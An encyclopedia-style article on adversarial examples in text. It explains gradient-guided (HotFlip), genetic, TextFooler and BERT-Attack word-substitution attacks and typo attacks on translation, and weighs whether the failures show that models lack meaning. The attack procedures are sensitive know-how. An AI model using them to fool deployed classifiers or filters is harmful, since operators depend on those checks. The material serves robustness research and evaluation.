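# Adversarial examples in natural language processing and whether they show that language models lack meaning

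## What an adversarial example in text is, and what it is said to show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong where a competent person would not. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) credits the term to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that changes too slight for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify a picture. NIST credits Jia and Liang (2017) with pioneering adversarial examples in text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they made question-answering systems fail by adding one irrelevant sentence to the passage. Other researchers have since caused similar failures with typos, synonyms, doubled spaces and rewording.

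A person who understands a question will usually answer it the same way whether or not it contains a typo. Some linguists, philosophers and AI researchers, including the cognitive scientist David Lobina, therefore take a model's failure on a question with a typo as evidence that it tracks the statistics of text without understanding what the text means. Others reject this inference or think such failures show something narrower.

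### From text to tokens to an answer

Current language models are neural networks called transformers, whose workings Millière and Buckner (2026) outline in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that starts out the same wherever the token occurs. The network's layers update these vectors one after another. At each layer, a mechanism called attention computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from other tokens, with larger weights for those that matter more in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it".

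A language model in the strict sense uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It writes by adding a likely token and running again. A classifier's last step instead turns the final vectors into a score for each of a few labels.

This process does not operate on letters as a reader sees them. A misspelt word may not be on the list, in which case the model receives two or three rare fragments instead of one familiar token. In *perturber*, a software library of 68 small text edits, Tran (2026) treats all the edits as alike in that they can change the sequence of tokens without changing the meaning. Such an edit to the original text is called a perturbation.

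Most of the evidence comes from three tasks. In sentiment classification, the model has to decide whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. For example, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" is a negative film review. In natural language inference (NLI), the model has to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. "The dog is asleep on the sofa" contradicts "The dog is running". In question answering, at least in its older form, the model has to find the answer in a passage. Jia and Liang use a paragraph about the Super Bowl and ask which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph gives the answer, John Elway.

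### The definition, and why it moves badly from images

Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, give the standard definition. Take a model $f$ and an input $x$ to which it assigns the label $l$. An adversarial example is the nearest input $x'$ that gets a different label:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = l,\; f(x') = l',\; l' \neq l$$

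This works well for images. An image is a grid of brightness values, each of which can be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, so the distance between two images can be calculated by subtraction. The search is also easy, because calculus gives the direction to change each pixel.

The formula requires the model's output to change but has no term for the right answer, so it also relies on an unstated assumption that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. Otherwise, the changed output may not be an error. The assumption is safe for images, since a change too small to see cannot turn a cat into a dog. In text, however, inserting "not" is a small edit by most standards and can change the right answer, so a model that changes its output in response may be correct.

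Text is also discrete, so no word lies a hundredth of the way from "film" to "films". One can change a word's embedding slightly, but as Belinkov and Glass note, the resulting vector may not correspond to any word, and one must then find the closest word that exists.

An edit to text cannot be hidden the way a faint change of colour can. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable, and *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) extends the point to a change of a single character. Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, a transformer, on film reviews. Changing "film" to "films" in the soundtrack review switched BERT's classification from negative to positive, but even an edit that small is visible to anyone who compares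 the two versions.

There are technical exceptions. Tran's library can insert zero-width spaces or replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The text looks unchanged on screen, but its character codes change, and so do its tokens. A failure on such an input probably reveals more about how computers encode text than about language. Readers who have no original to compare often miss visible edits too. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* describes human tests in which participants who had to pinpoint the changes found the altered words about half the time.

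### What counts as a small change

If "imperceptible" is the wrong standard for text, we need another way to define how close a changed text is to the original. Edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, is an obvious candidate, but it can count a harmful change as smaller than a harmless one. Morris and colleagues try several changes on Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Turning "summer's" into "winter's" takes four replacements and ruins the meaning. Another version misspells "compare", puts a small "i" for "I" and writes "5umm3r's". That takes nine edits, yet a reader can still fully recover the original line.

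Embedding distance is meant to be a better measure. It compares vectors, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The vectors can represent single words, or whole sentences, each turned into one vector by an encoder. But words with similar vectors tend to be words that appear in similar contexts, and these need not be synonyms. To change what a question was about, Jia and Liang replaced names with near neighbours in an embedding space, so that "ABC" became "NBC", a different television network. Designers of synonym attacks often use embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart, which helps, but a person still has to decide how close two vectors must be for a swap to be allowed.

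The remaining option is to ignore distance and ask whether the correct answer has stayed the same. Jia and Liang call an altered example valid if a human would judge the stated answer correct for the altered question and passage, and they add only loosely that the example should also be "close" to the original. The first condition matters more because, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) explains, an edit that changes the correct output along with the model's output defeats the purpose of the exercise.

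An edit can preserve a text's meaning without preserving the correct answer, and vice versa. Morris and colleagues imagine a program that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense but changes the correct label. Jia and Liang's extra sentence adds to what the passage says without changing the correct answer. So "meaning-preserving" has to be defined relative to a task, as leaving unchanged the correct answer and the information needed to reach it.

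In a rough check of how these measures relate, Tran compared the two distances with verdicts from a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, on whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning. All the pairs derive from six short texts. Cosine similarity of embeddings correlated with the verdicts at 0.57, and edit distance at −0.37. Tran calls edit distance nearly independent of the verdict, which somewhat understates a correlation of −0.37, but neither measure comes close to replacing the judgement itself. It is also awkward to rely on a language model or an embedding to certify sameness of meaning in a debate over whether such systems have access to meaning at all. Human judgement remains the standard, but it is slow and expensive.

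### Oversensitivity and overstability

Oversensitivity, one of two opposite ways a model can go wrong, is a change of answer when the meaning has not changed. In one case Tran recorded, a model was given the multiple-choice science question "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" and correctly chose wind. It chose snow when the question began "Which off the following".

Overstability is a failure to respond where the meaning *has* changed. Jia and Liang illustrate it with two sentences:

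- Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880.
- Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881.

The person and the year both differ, and a system that treats the sentences as equivalent has failed to detect this. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) tests models with "Should-Not-Change" edits, which keep the meaning, and "Should-Change" edits, which alter it subtly. A good dialogue model should change its response only after the second kind of edit.

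An error cannot always be classed as oversensitivity or overstability from the output alone. Jia and Liang added to the Super Bowl paragraph a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The system's answer changed from John Elway to Jeff Dean although the correct answer had not changed, which looks like oversensitivity. Jia and Liang call it overstability, which is plausible because the system failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

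The two failures support different conclusions. The precipitation case shows an answer depending on something other than meaning, but the system might still handle the question properly whenever the text is clean. Overstability is stronger evidence of shallow word-matching, because the input is legible and a change in its meaning doesn't affect the result. It still doesn't show whether the system is unable to make the distinction at all or has learned that one particular test doesn't require it.

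### Searching for the worst case

How an example was found also affects what it proves. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's internal workings, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Those outputs may be just the answer, or they may also include the model's confidence in each answer.

White-box access makes gradients available. A gradient gives how fast the model's error would rise if each number in an embedding changed. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used a gradient-based method called HotFlip on six small language models. They picked random positions in a text and used the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the error there. The estimate is $(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla L$, the change in the embedding multiplied by the gradient of the error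 $L$. For each position, they then tested the 50 tokens with the highest estimates and kept the one that raised the error most. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions.

The error measure is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each successive token, so higher is worse. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the error was 3.92 on clean text. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, it rose to 4.81 for random tokens and 5.38 for chosen ones. Chosen tokens raised the error more than random ones in all six models. Part of the rise doesn't reflect a flaw in the models, because text full of stray tokens is hard for anyone to predict, and the edits aren't designed to preserve meaning. The comparison between random and chosen tokens isolates the extra error that comes from choosing the replacement.

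Black-box search can be just as selective. In Jia and Liang's main test, people approved up to five distracting sentences per question, and the attack kept whichever one lowered the system's score the most. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the given answer and the right one, fell from 75.7 to 31.3 out of 100 across four systems, all older than today's transformer models. When the attack used a single approved sentence picked at random, the average was about 43.

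People took the same tests. Their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random added sentence, and to 79.5 when only the worst case counted. Jia and Liang attribute most of the larger drop to ordinary slips, since anyone will score lower when only the worst of five attempts counts. A fair comparison between people and machines has to search equally hard for mistakes in both.

Worst-case search can find an error even when errors are rare, while random noise gives some idea of how common they are. Word confusions such as writing "off" for "of" lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over the 1,172 questions in Tran's test.

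### What "lacks meaning" might deny

The claim that language models lack meaning can deny at least three things, and adversarial examples bear on them very unequally.

The claim that language models lack meaning may be that their words don't mean anything. Millière and Buckner cite Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained on text alone has no connection to the things words stand for, and so cannot produce genuinely meaningful output. Because that argument starts from how the model learned, it would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake. Errors also don't make text meaningless, since an encyclopedia full of them still consists of meaningful sentences.

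The claim that a language model lacks meaning may instead be that the model doesn't understand the words, whatever they mean, just as a printed book doesn't understand the meaningful sentences it contains. Jia and Liang were concerned with understanding in this sense when they said the systems of 2017 were unlikely to truly understand language.

The claim that language models lack meaning may instead mean that they can't reliably use words according to their meaning. Adversarial examples are direct evidence of this, but a failure doesn't necessarily show that the ability is missing. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that when vague instructions led models to choose wrong labels, a simple classifier could still extract the relevant task information from the models' internal activations.

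## How word-substitution attacks work, and whether their edits keep the meaning

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with intended synonyms to make a classifier change its answer. Someone who knows that "movie" and "film" mean the same thing will classify a review the same way whichever word it contains, so a classifier that changes its answer seems to be responding to the word rather than its meaning. Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups automated the search for such swaps and reported fooling accurate classifiers on most of the texts they tried. When other researchers checked the swaps, they found that most of the new words were poor substitutes for the old ones.

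The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs for which an attack finds an edit that changes the model's answer. Some papers instead report the model's accuracy after the attack. If accuracy falls from 90.9% to 13.6%, the success rate is 1 − 13.6/90.9, or 85%. Neither number measures whether the edited text keeps its original meaning.

### Following the gradient: HotFlip

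HotFlip, the white-box method that Chan and colleagues ran on small language models, began as an attack on a classifier that processes text character by character. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character, so replacing $a$ with $b$ moves the 1. The gradient of the loss $L$ (the model's error) has one entry for each position in the list, and the estimated rise in loss is the difference between two entries:

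$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

The same formula works for whole words. A model uses a word's one-hot list to look up its embedding, which is one row of a table, so by the chain rule the difference in the formula equals $(e_b - e_a)\cdot\nabla_e L$, the estimate that Chan and colleagues used.

Suppose that a classifier correctly labels a review containing "moving" as positive, and that embeddings have only two numbers (all the values here are invented). "Moving" is (0.9, 0.2), "touching" is (0.7, 0.5) and "stirring" is (0.4, 0.1). The gradient at "moving" is (−0.6, 0.5), so the loss rises when the first number falls or the second grows. The candidates score as follows:

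- touching: (−0.2)(−0.6) + (0.3)(0.5) = 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27
- stirring: (−0.5)(−0.6) + (−0.1)(0.5) = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25

"Touching" has the highest score by a small margin, but the true loss could easily reverse the order. The score extends the slope at "moving" in a straight line, whereas a network's loss curves. "Stirring" is also further from "moving" (a distance of 0.51, against 0.36 for "touching"), so curvature can affect its loss more. If the loss had a second derivative of 1 along the first number and no other curvature, each score would rise by half the squared change in that number, to 0.29 for "touching" and 0.375 for "stirring". To know which swap raises the loss more, an attacker has to run the model on the leading candidates and measure it.

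Even when a swap actually raises the loss, the classifier's answer may not change. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the right label, so a rise of 0.27 lowers that probability from 95% to about 73%. Changing the answer often takes several swaps, so Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each one and use beam search, which keeps the few best combinations of swaps at each step.

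The attack's main target was a model that combined convolutional and recurrent layers, two older designs, to sort stories from the AG News dataset into four topics. By changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the model give wrong answers with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the model's label for a story about Soweto from World to Sci/Tech. The changes had little effect on crowd workers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on clean text and 85.71% on altered text.

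Swapping whole words is riskier, because the gradient contains no information about what a word means. The most damaging replacement for "good" may be "bad", and a classifier should change its answer after that swap. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they excluded function words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules, they found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the sentences that a convolutional sentiment classifier had got right. *OutFlip* (2021), which adapts the method to another purpose, describes it as a search for the highest score under similar conditions.

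### Breeding sentences: the genetic attack

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the model's answers and its confidence in them. Such an attacker cannot compute the model's gradients, so they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and combines the most promising ones.

To make a single swap, the program picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and finds up to eight of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to push antonyms apart. A separate language model keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words. The program then tries each on the target classifier and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

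The first generation consists of sixty copies of the text, each with one swap. If the model mislabels the best copy, the search ends. Otherwise that copy passes unchanged into the next generation, and pairs of parents produce the rest. More successful texts are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, so "horrific acting, terrible plot" and "terrible acting, awful plot" could produce "horrific acting, awful plot". Each child then gets another swap. The search stops unsuccessfully after 20 generations, or if it would require changing more than a fifth of the words (a quarter for NLI).

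Alzantot and colleagues attacked two models, neither of them a transformer. The first was an LSTM, a network that processes words in order while updating a running summary. It classified film reviews from the IMDB website with 90% accuracy. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the same kind of swap without breeding succeeded on 52%. The second model was an NLI model with 83% accuracy, and the attack succeeded on 70% of 500 sentence pairs. This model starts by adding up the word vectors in each sentence, so it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Its failures are poor evidence about transformers, which have access to word order.

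### Ranking the words: TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Most of the later checks concern TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It also needs only the model's answers and confidence. The program starts by deleting each word in turn to see how far confidence in the right label drops. If a review is 90% negative with "terrible" and 60% negative without it, "terrible" scores 0.30. When deleting a word changes the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. The program then works down the list from the highest score, skipping function words. For each word it takes these steps:

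1. Collect up to 50 nearest neighbours from embeddings adjusted to separate antonyms.
2. Discard any with a different part of speech.
3. Insert each remaining candidate into the text, compare the new version with the old one using a sentence encoder, and discard candidates that bring the similarity below a threshold.
4. If any survivor changes the model's answer, keep the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. Otherwise keep the survivor that lowers confidence the most and move to the next word.

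Jin and colleagues tested convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT on five classification datasets, with 1,000 texts from each, and tested BERT and two older models on two NLI datasets. Changing 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. Changing about a fifth of the words cut its accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, an NLI dataset of short sentence pairs. Much of the drop on these two datasets came from using the ranking to choose which words to change. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random positions, BERT's accuracy was still 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI.

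*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT itself to generate replacement words. The method scores each word by masking it and measuring the effect on the target classifier, then uses an ordinary copy of BERT to find the most likely words for that position. It leaves the original word visible in this second step because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily predict "dog". For sentiment tasks, it also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% on IMDB by changing 4.4% of the words, and to 5.1% on Yelp reviews.

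By these figures, substituting a few synonyms could make one of the best text classifiers of the time misclassify nearly every input. But some of the published examples give reason to doubt that the edits keep the meaning. One BERT-Attack example changes "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it". Another starts from "Some rooms have balconies", which the dataset labels as contradicting "All of the rooms have balconies off of them". The attack replaces "some" with "many", and Li and colleagues count the model's new answer, neutral, as an error. But "many" does not mean "some". Strictly, both words leave open the possibility that all the rooms have balconies, so "neutral" is a defensible answer to both versions.

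### Asking readers the right question

The designers of these attacks ran human studies, with mostly reassuring results. Alzantot and colleagues gave 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs. Their judges also compared each altered text with its original, scoring 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar. The average was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the SNLI pairs.

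In these studies, people judged what label a text deserved or how similar two texts were. Neither judgment establishes whether the edits kept the meaning. A long review can still be plainly negative after several of its sentences lose their original meaning, and Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change what is said. Alzantot and colleagues, who used a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), describe their average rating of 2.23 as a small difference, though it is close to the midpoint of 2.5.

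Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each original and its edited version to ten crowd workers, with the differing characters highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4 ("agree") to count a change as meaning-preserving. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. One edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT arguably was right to change its classification from positive to negative.

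In a separate test on short film reviews, people judged whether each text was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors after the edits than before.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached the harshest verdict in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They examined TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and BAE. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and BAE, like BERT-Attack, takes them from BERT. For each attack, crowd workers saw 100 swaps with a few words of context on either side and rated on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning. The share of swaps that scored at least 5, "somewhat agree", was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack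 and 3% for BAE.

An attack usually needs several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every swap is. If a share $q$ of individual swaps is valid and a fraction $p(i)$ of attacks use $i$ swaps, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

With $q$ at 24%, an attack with two swaps has about a 6% chance of being valid, and one with five swaps has less than a 0.1% chance. Across the actual attacks, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid. Their headline figure, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning, comes from these estimates.

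That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody rated the complete texts, and it assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this assumption makes the attacks look better than they are, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes even when each is acceptable alone. But it could also make them look worse. If a quarter of texts consisted of words with good synonyms and the rest contained no such words, a quarter of swaps and a quarter of attacks would be valid, however many swaps each attack used. The formula would put the share of valid five-swap attacks at 0.1%. The low ratings for individual swaps are more secure than the 96% to 99%, and they are low enough to count against the attacks on their own.

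### Why the filters let bad swaps through

The attacks were supposed to screen out bad substitutes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) traced their failure to do so partly to the lists of candidates they choose from. Even PWWS, which takes its candidates from the hand-built database WordNet, ignores which sense of a word is in use. For the sense of "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet's only synonym is "commend". Another sense, as in a travel agent recommending caution, adds "urge" and "advocate", and PWWS treats all three as equally good.

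Chiang and Lee sorted the 26,600 word replacements that PWWS made in 4,140 successful attacks on a BERT news classifier. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms of the word in another sense. Most of the rest were different forms of the same word.

Attacks that rely on embeddings or on BERT start from worse lists of candidate words. Of the 30 nearest neighbours in the antonym-adjusted embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense. For BERT's candidates, the average was 0.08 when the original word was masked and 0.14 when it was visible. About 27 to 29 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word.

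This standard is strict, because WordNet omits many substitutes that a reader would accept. The program that identified each word's sense will also sometimes have been wrong. A replacement can fail the test without changing the correct label, since a story about a football match is still a sports story after some very odd word choices. The results show that these attacks seldom swap synonyms, but they don't show that the edits changed the correct label.

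The similarity filters do not make up for poor lists. Chiang and Lee tested how well a threshold on word similarity separates synonyms that fit the original word's sense from those that don't. It scored 0.627, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The threshold removed antonyms almost perfectly (0.980), as expected from embeddings designed to push antonyms apart. Sentence encoders did worse. Attacks typically set the minimum sentence similarity at about 0.85 or lower, but replacing up to ten words with random common words still left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or higher. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did.

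Hauser and colleagues found a further flaw in TextFooler. Its sentence filter compared each new version with the previous one instead of the original. A similarity threshold of 0.88 permits an angle of up to about 28 degrees between two sentence vectors. Three steps of that size in the same direction would each pass the filter, but together they could put the final version about 85 degrees from the original, where the similarity is close to zero.

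### What happens to the success rates

If many successful attacks depend on bad substitutions, stricter filters should lower the success rate. Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare each altered version with the original text and then raised its thresholds. The table gives its success rates against BERT.

| Version of TextFooler | AG News (%) | Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 85.0 | 90.5 |
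| Same thresholds, compared with the original text | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| Word similarity 0.7, sentence similarity 0.9 | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| Word similarity 0.8, sentence similarity 0.9 | 7.5 | 11.1 |

Correcting only the comparison, with the thresholds unchanged, removed more than two thirds of the successful attacks on AG News and nearly half of those on Yelp.

Morris and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with thresholds based on human judgement. They asked crowd workers about word pairs and whole passages at different levels of similarity, and set each threshold at the level where people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. The thresholds were 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, well above TextFooler's settings. Morris and colleagues also rejected any swap that introduced an error flagged by LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. The table compares TextFooler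 with this stricter version, again attacking BERT, and gives the average human rating for preserved meaning where they collected one.

| Dataset | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Rating before (1–5) | Rating after (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
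| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar check.

Lax filters had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, which suggested that it had a better search method. But when Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same filters on short movie reviews, the genetic search succeeded more often with both the loose filters (95.0% to 91.1%) and the strict ones (12.0% to 10.6%), though under the strict filters it needed over 160 times as many queries to the model. Hauser and colleagues suspect that publication incentives encouraged lax filters, since an attack with a record success rate is easier to publish.

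Even the strict version is an imperfect test. Morris and colleagues report that it introduced no grammatical errors, but they measured errors with LanguageTool, the same checker that did the filtering. Chiang and Lee put about four wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct sentences and found that LanguageTool flagged only about one per sentence. They also found that high similarity thresholds favour other forms of the same word over true synonyms. For example, "recommend" is closer to "recommends" than to "commend". Many of the strict version's successes are therefore ungrammatical inflections. Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds also discard swaps that people had accepted at lower similarity, so some valid attacks go uncounted.

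### When the meaning changes but the answer does not

If an edit only has to preserve the correct answer and the reasoning that leads to it, the share of valid attacks is higher than Hauser and colleagues' 1% to 4%. How much higher depends on the task.

Word substitutions are more likely to change the correct answer in natural language inference (NLI) than in sentiment classification. Jin and colleagues admit that if the premise is about a kid running and the attack changes "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", the correct answer goes from entailment to neutral. In a film review, many words have no bearing on whether the writer liked the film. Human results for BERT-Attack show the same contrast. Li and colleagues took the majority answer of three annotators on 100 original and 100 altered texts for each task. The annotators' accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB reviews and from 90%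 to 70% on MultiNLI. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the attack altering words that the premise and hypothesis share, which judges rely on. But that means the edits removed information that people needed to answer.

People still scored 70% on MultiNLI after the attack, while BERT scored between 7% and 14%, depending on the part of the dataset and which of the two sentences was altered. Most of that gap cannot come from edits that changed the correct answer.

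Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tried to measure the overstatement directly. They ran five attacks on 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters, all trained further for AG News or MultiNLI. GPT-4 judged the correct label for 100 altered examples from each dataset. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer was wrong, the correct label had not changed, and a separate detector had not flagged the text as an attack. TextFooler's success rate on MultiNLI against GPT2-XL, the 1.6-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, was 94.9% under the old definition and 6% under the new one.

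Much of this striking drop is irrelevant to meaning. The detector was a copy of BERT that Gupta and colleagues had trained to recognise TextFooler's output. Counting its detections makes sense when judging whether a deployed system is secure. But when judging whether GPT2-XL handles language properly, its wrong answers should count even if another program detected the attack.

According to GPT-4's labels, TextFooler changed the correct answer in about 40% of MultiNLI cases, averaged over the 19 models. On AG News the rate ranged from 11% to 32% across attacks. If the 40% holds for GPT2-XL, whose answer changed in 94.9% of cases, then in at least 55% of all cases the model was wrong even though the correct answer had stayed the same. This figure is rough, because Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 gets 10% to 20% of the labels wrong, but it is still closer to the old success rate than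 to the new one.

So a text can fail Hauser and colleagues' test and still pass this one. In a lukewarm review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", and BERT's classification changed from negative to positive. The phrase no longer means the same, but a reader would still call the review lukewarm, so BERT made an error. This shows that BERT handles strange wording worse than people do, but not that it fails to recognise synonyms, because "smithereens" isn't a synonym of "bits" in that sentence.

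### How much of this bears on meaning

The original argument was that a model that understood meaning would give the same answer when a word was replaced with a synonym. Only substitutions that keep the meaning can test that claim. Attacks on BERT succeeded on 85% to 95% of inputs with the original filters, but on only 5% to 15% with strict ones. The strict filters have flaws that bias this result in both directions, so a reasonable estimate is that meaning-preserving substitutions fooled classifiers of that period on about one input in ten.

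One in ten is still far too many for a system that reliably understands the words. The strict version of TextFooler reversed BERT's classification of a film review by changing "film" to "films", an edit that would not change any competent reader's mind. But all these figures are worst cases for the model. No one has run a comparable search for the synonyms most likely to mislead human readers, so the studies don't show how large a gap would remain if models and people were tested the same way.

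Hauser and colleagues' word counts partly explain the failures. In AG News, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the classifier's training data, and the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. The removed words were also typical of the correct category far more often than the inserted ones. Many of the rare words had appeared in BERT's earlier general training, but the classifier's training data contained little evidence of how they related to the labels. A classifier that relied entirely on counts of individual words would fail in the same way, so this pattern supports the view that BERT's answers depended heavily on associations between individual words and labels. It doesn't show that BERT had nothing else to use, and the counts for inserted words include the many bad substitutes.

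Some of the 41 examples from HotFlip are more informative, though they come from a convolutional network. One review calls "Enigma" a good name for a film so deliberately obtuse. Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive. The classifier correctly treated "terrific" as stronger praise than "good", but it did not account for the fact that the praise applied to the title and the complaint to the film. This is a failure to combine the meanings of words, whether or not "terrific" counts as a synonym of "good".

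A model that passed every synonym test could still fail on other paraphrases. In *The King is Naked* (2021), La Malfa and Kwiatkowska argue that robustness to word swaps covers too little of language to count as understanding. A classifier may correctly label "the movie was good" and every version that substitutes "film" or "nice", but still fail on "an enjoyable thriller", which one-for-one swaps can't produce.

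## Typos, rewording and irrelevant text: how much models lose

Besides substituting words, researchers have misspelt words, rephrased whole questions and added irrelevant text, all in ways that wouldn't mislead a human reader. Misspellings reduce models' performance much less than they did in 2017, but every model in the studies below still does worse after at least one of these edits. How much we can infer about a model's understanding from these drops in performance depends on what kind of mistake the edit causes and how often the model makes that mistake without the edit.

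### Misspelt text in translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, gave translation systems misspelt French, German and Czech. They scored the English output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One test swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of four letters or more, so that "noise" became "nosie". Another replaced a letter in each word with one next to it on the keyboard. For a more realistic test, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing. They substituted a misspelling for every word that had one in the collection, which altered 40% to 50% of the words.

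Nematus, a leading translation system, scored 34.2 on clean German text, 10.7 with real misspellings, 3.4 with swapped letters and 0.6 with keyboard typos. Google Translate fell from 43.3 on clean French text to 16.7 with real misspellings, and running a spell-checker first raised its score only to 21.4. A native speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled German sentence about the order of letters in words, but one of the systems translated part of it as "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

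Later systems lose far less quality to typos. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, added typos to a growing share of the words and estimated how many points each system would lose if every word contained one. They measured quality with COMET, a model trained to score translations. For swapped letters in English-to-German translation, the estimated loss was 73.6 points for OPUS, a small transformer trained only on this language pair. It was 22.5 for NLLB, a larger model covering 202 languages, and 3.9 for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's general-purpose model. None of the openly available models was trained or designed specifically for robustness.

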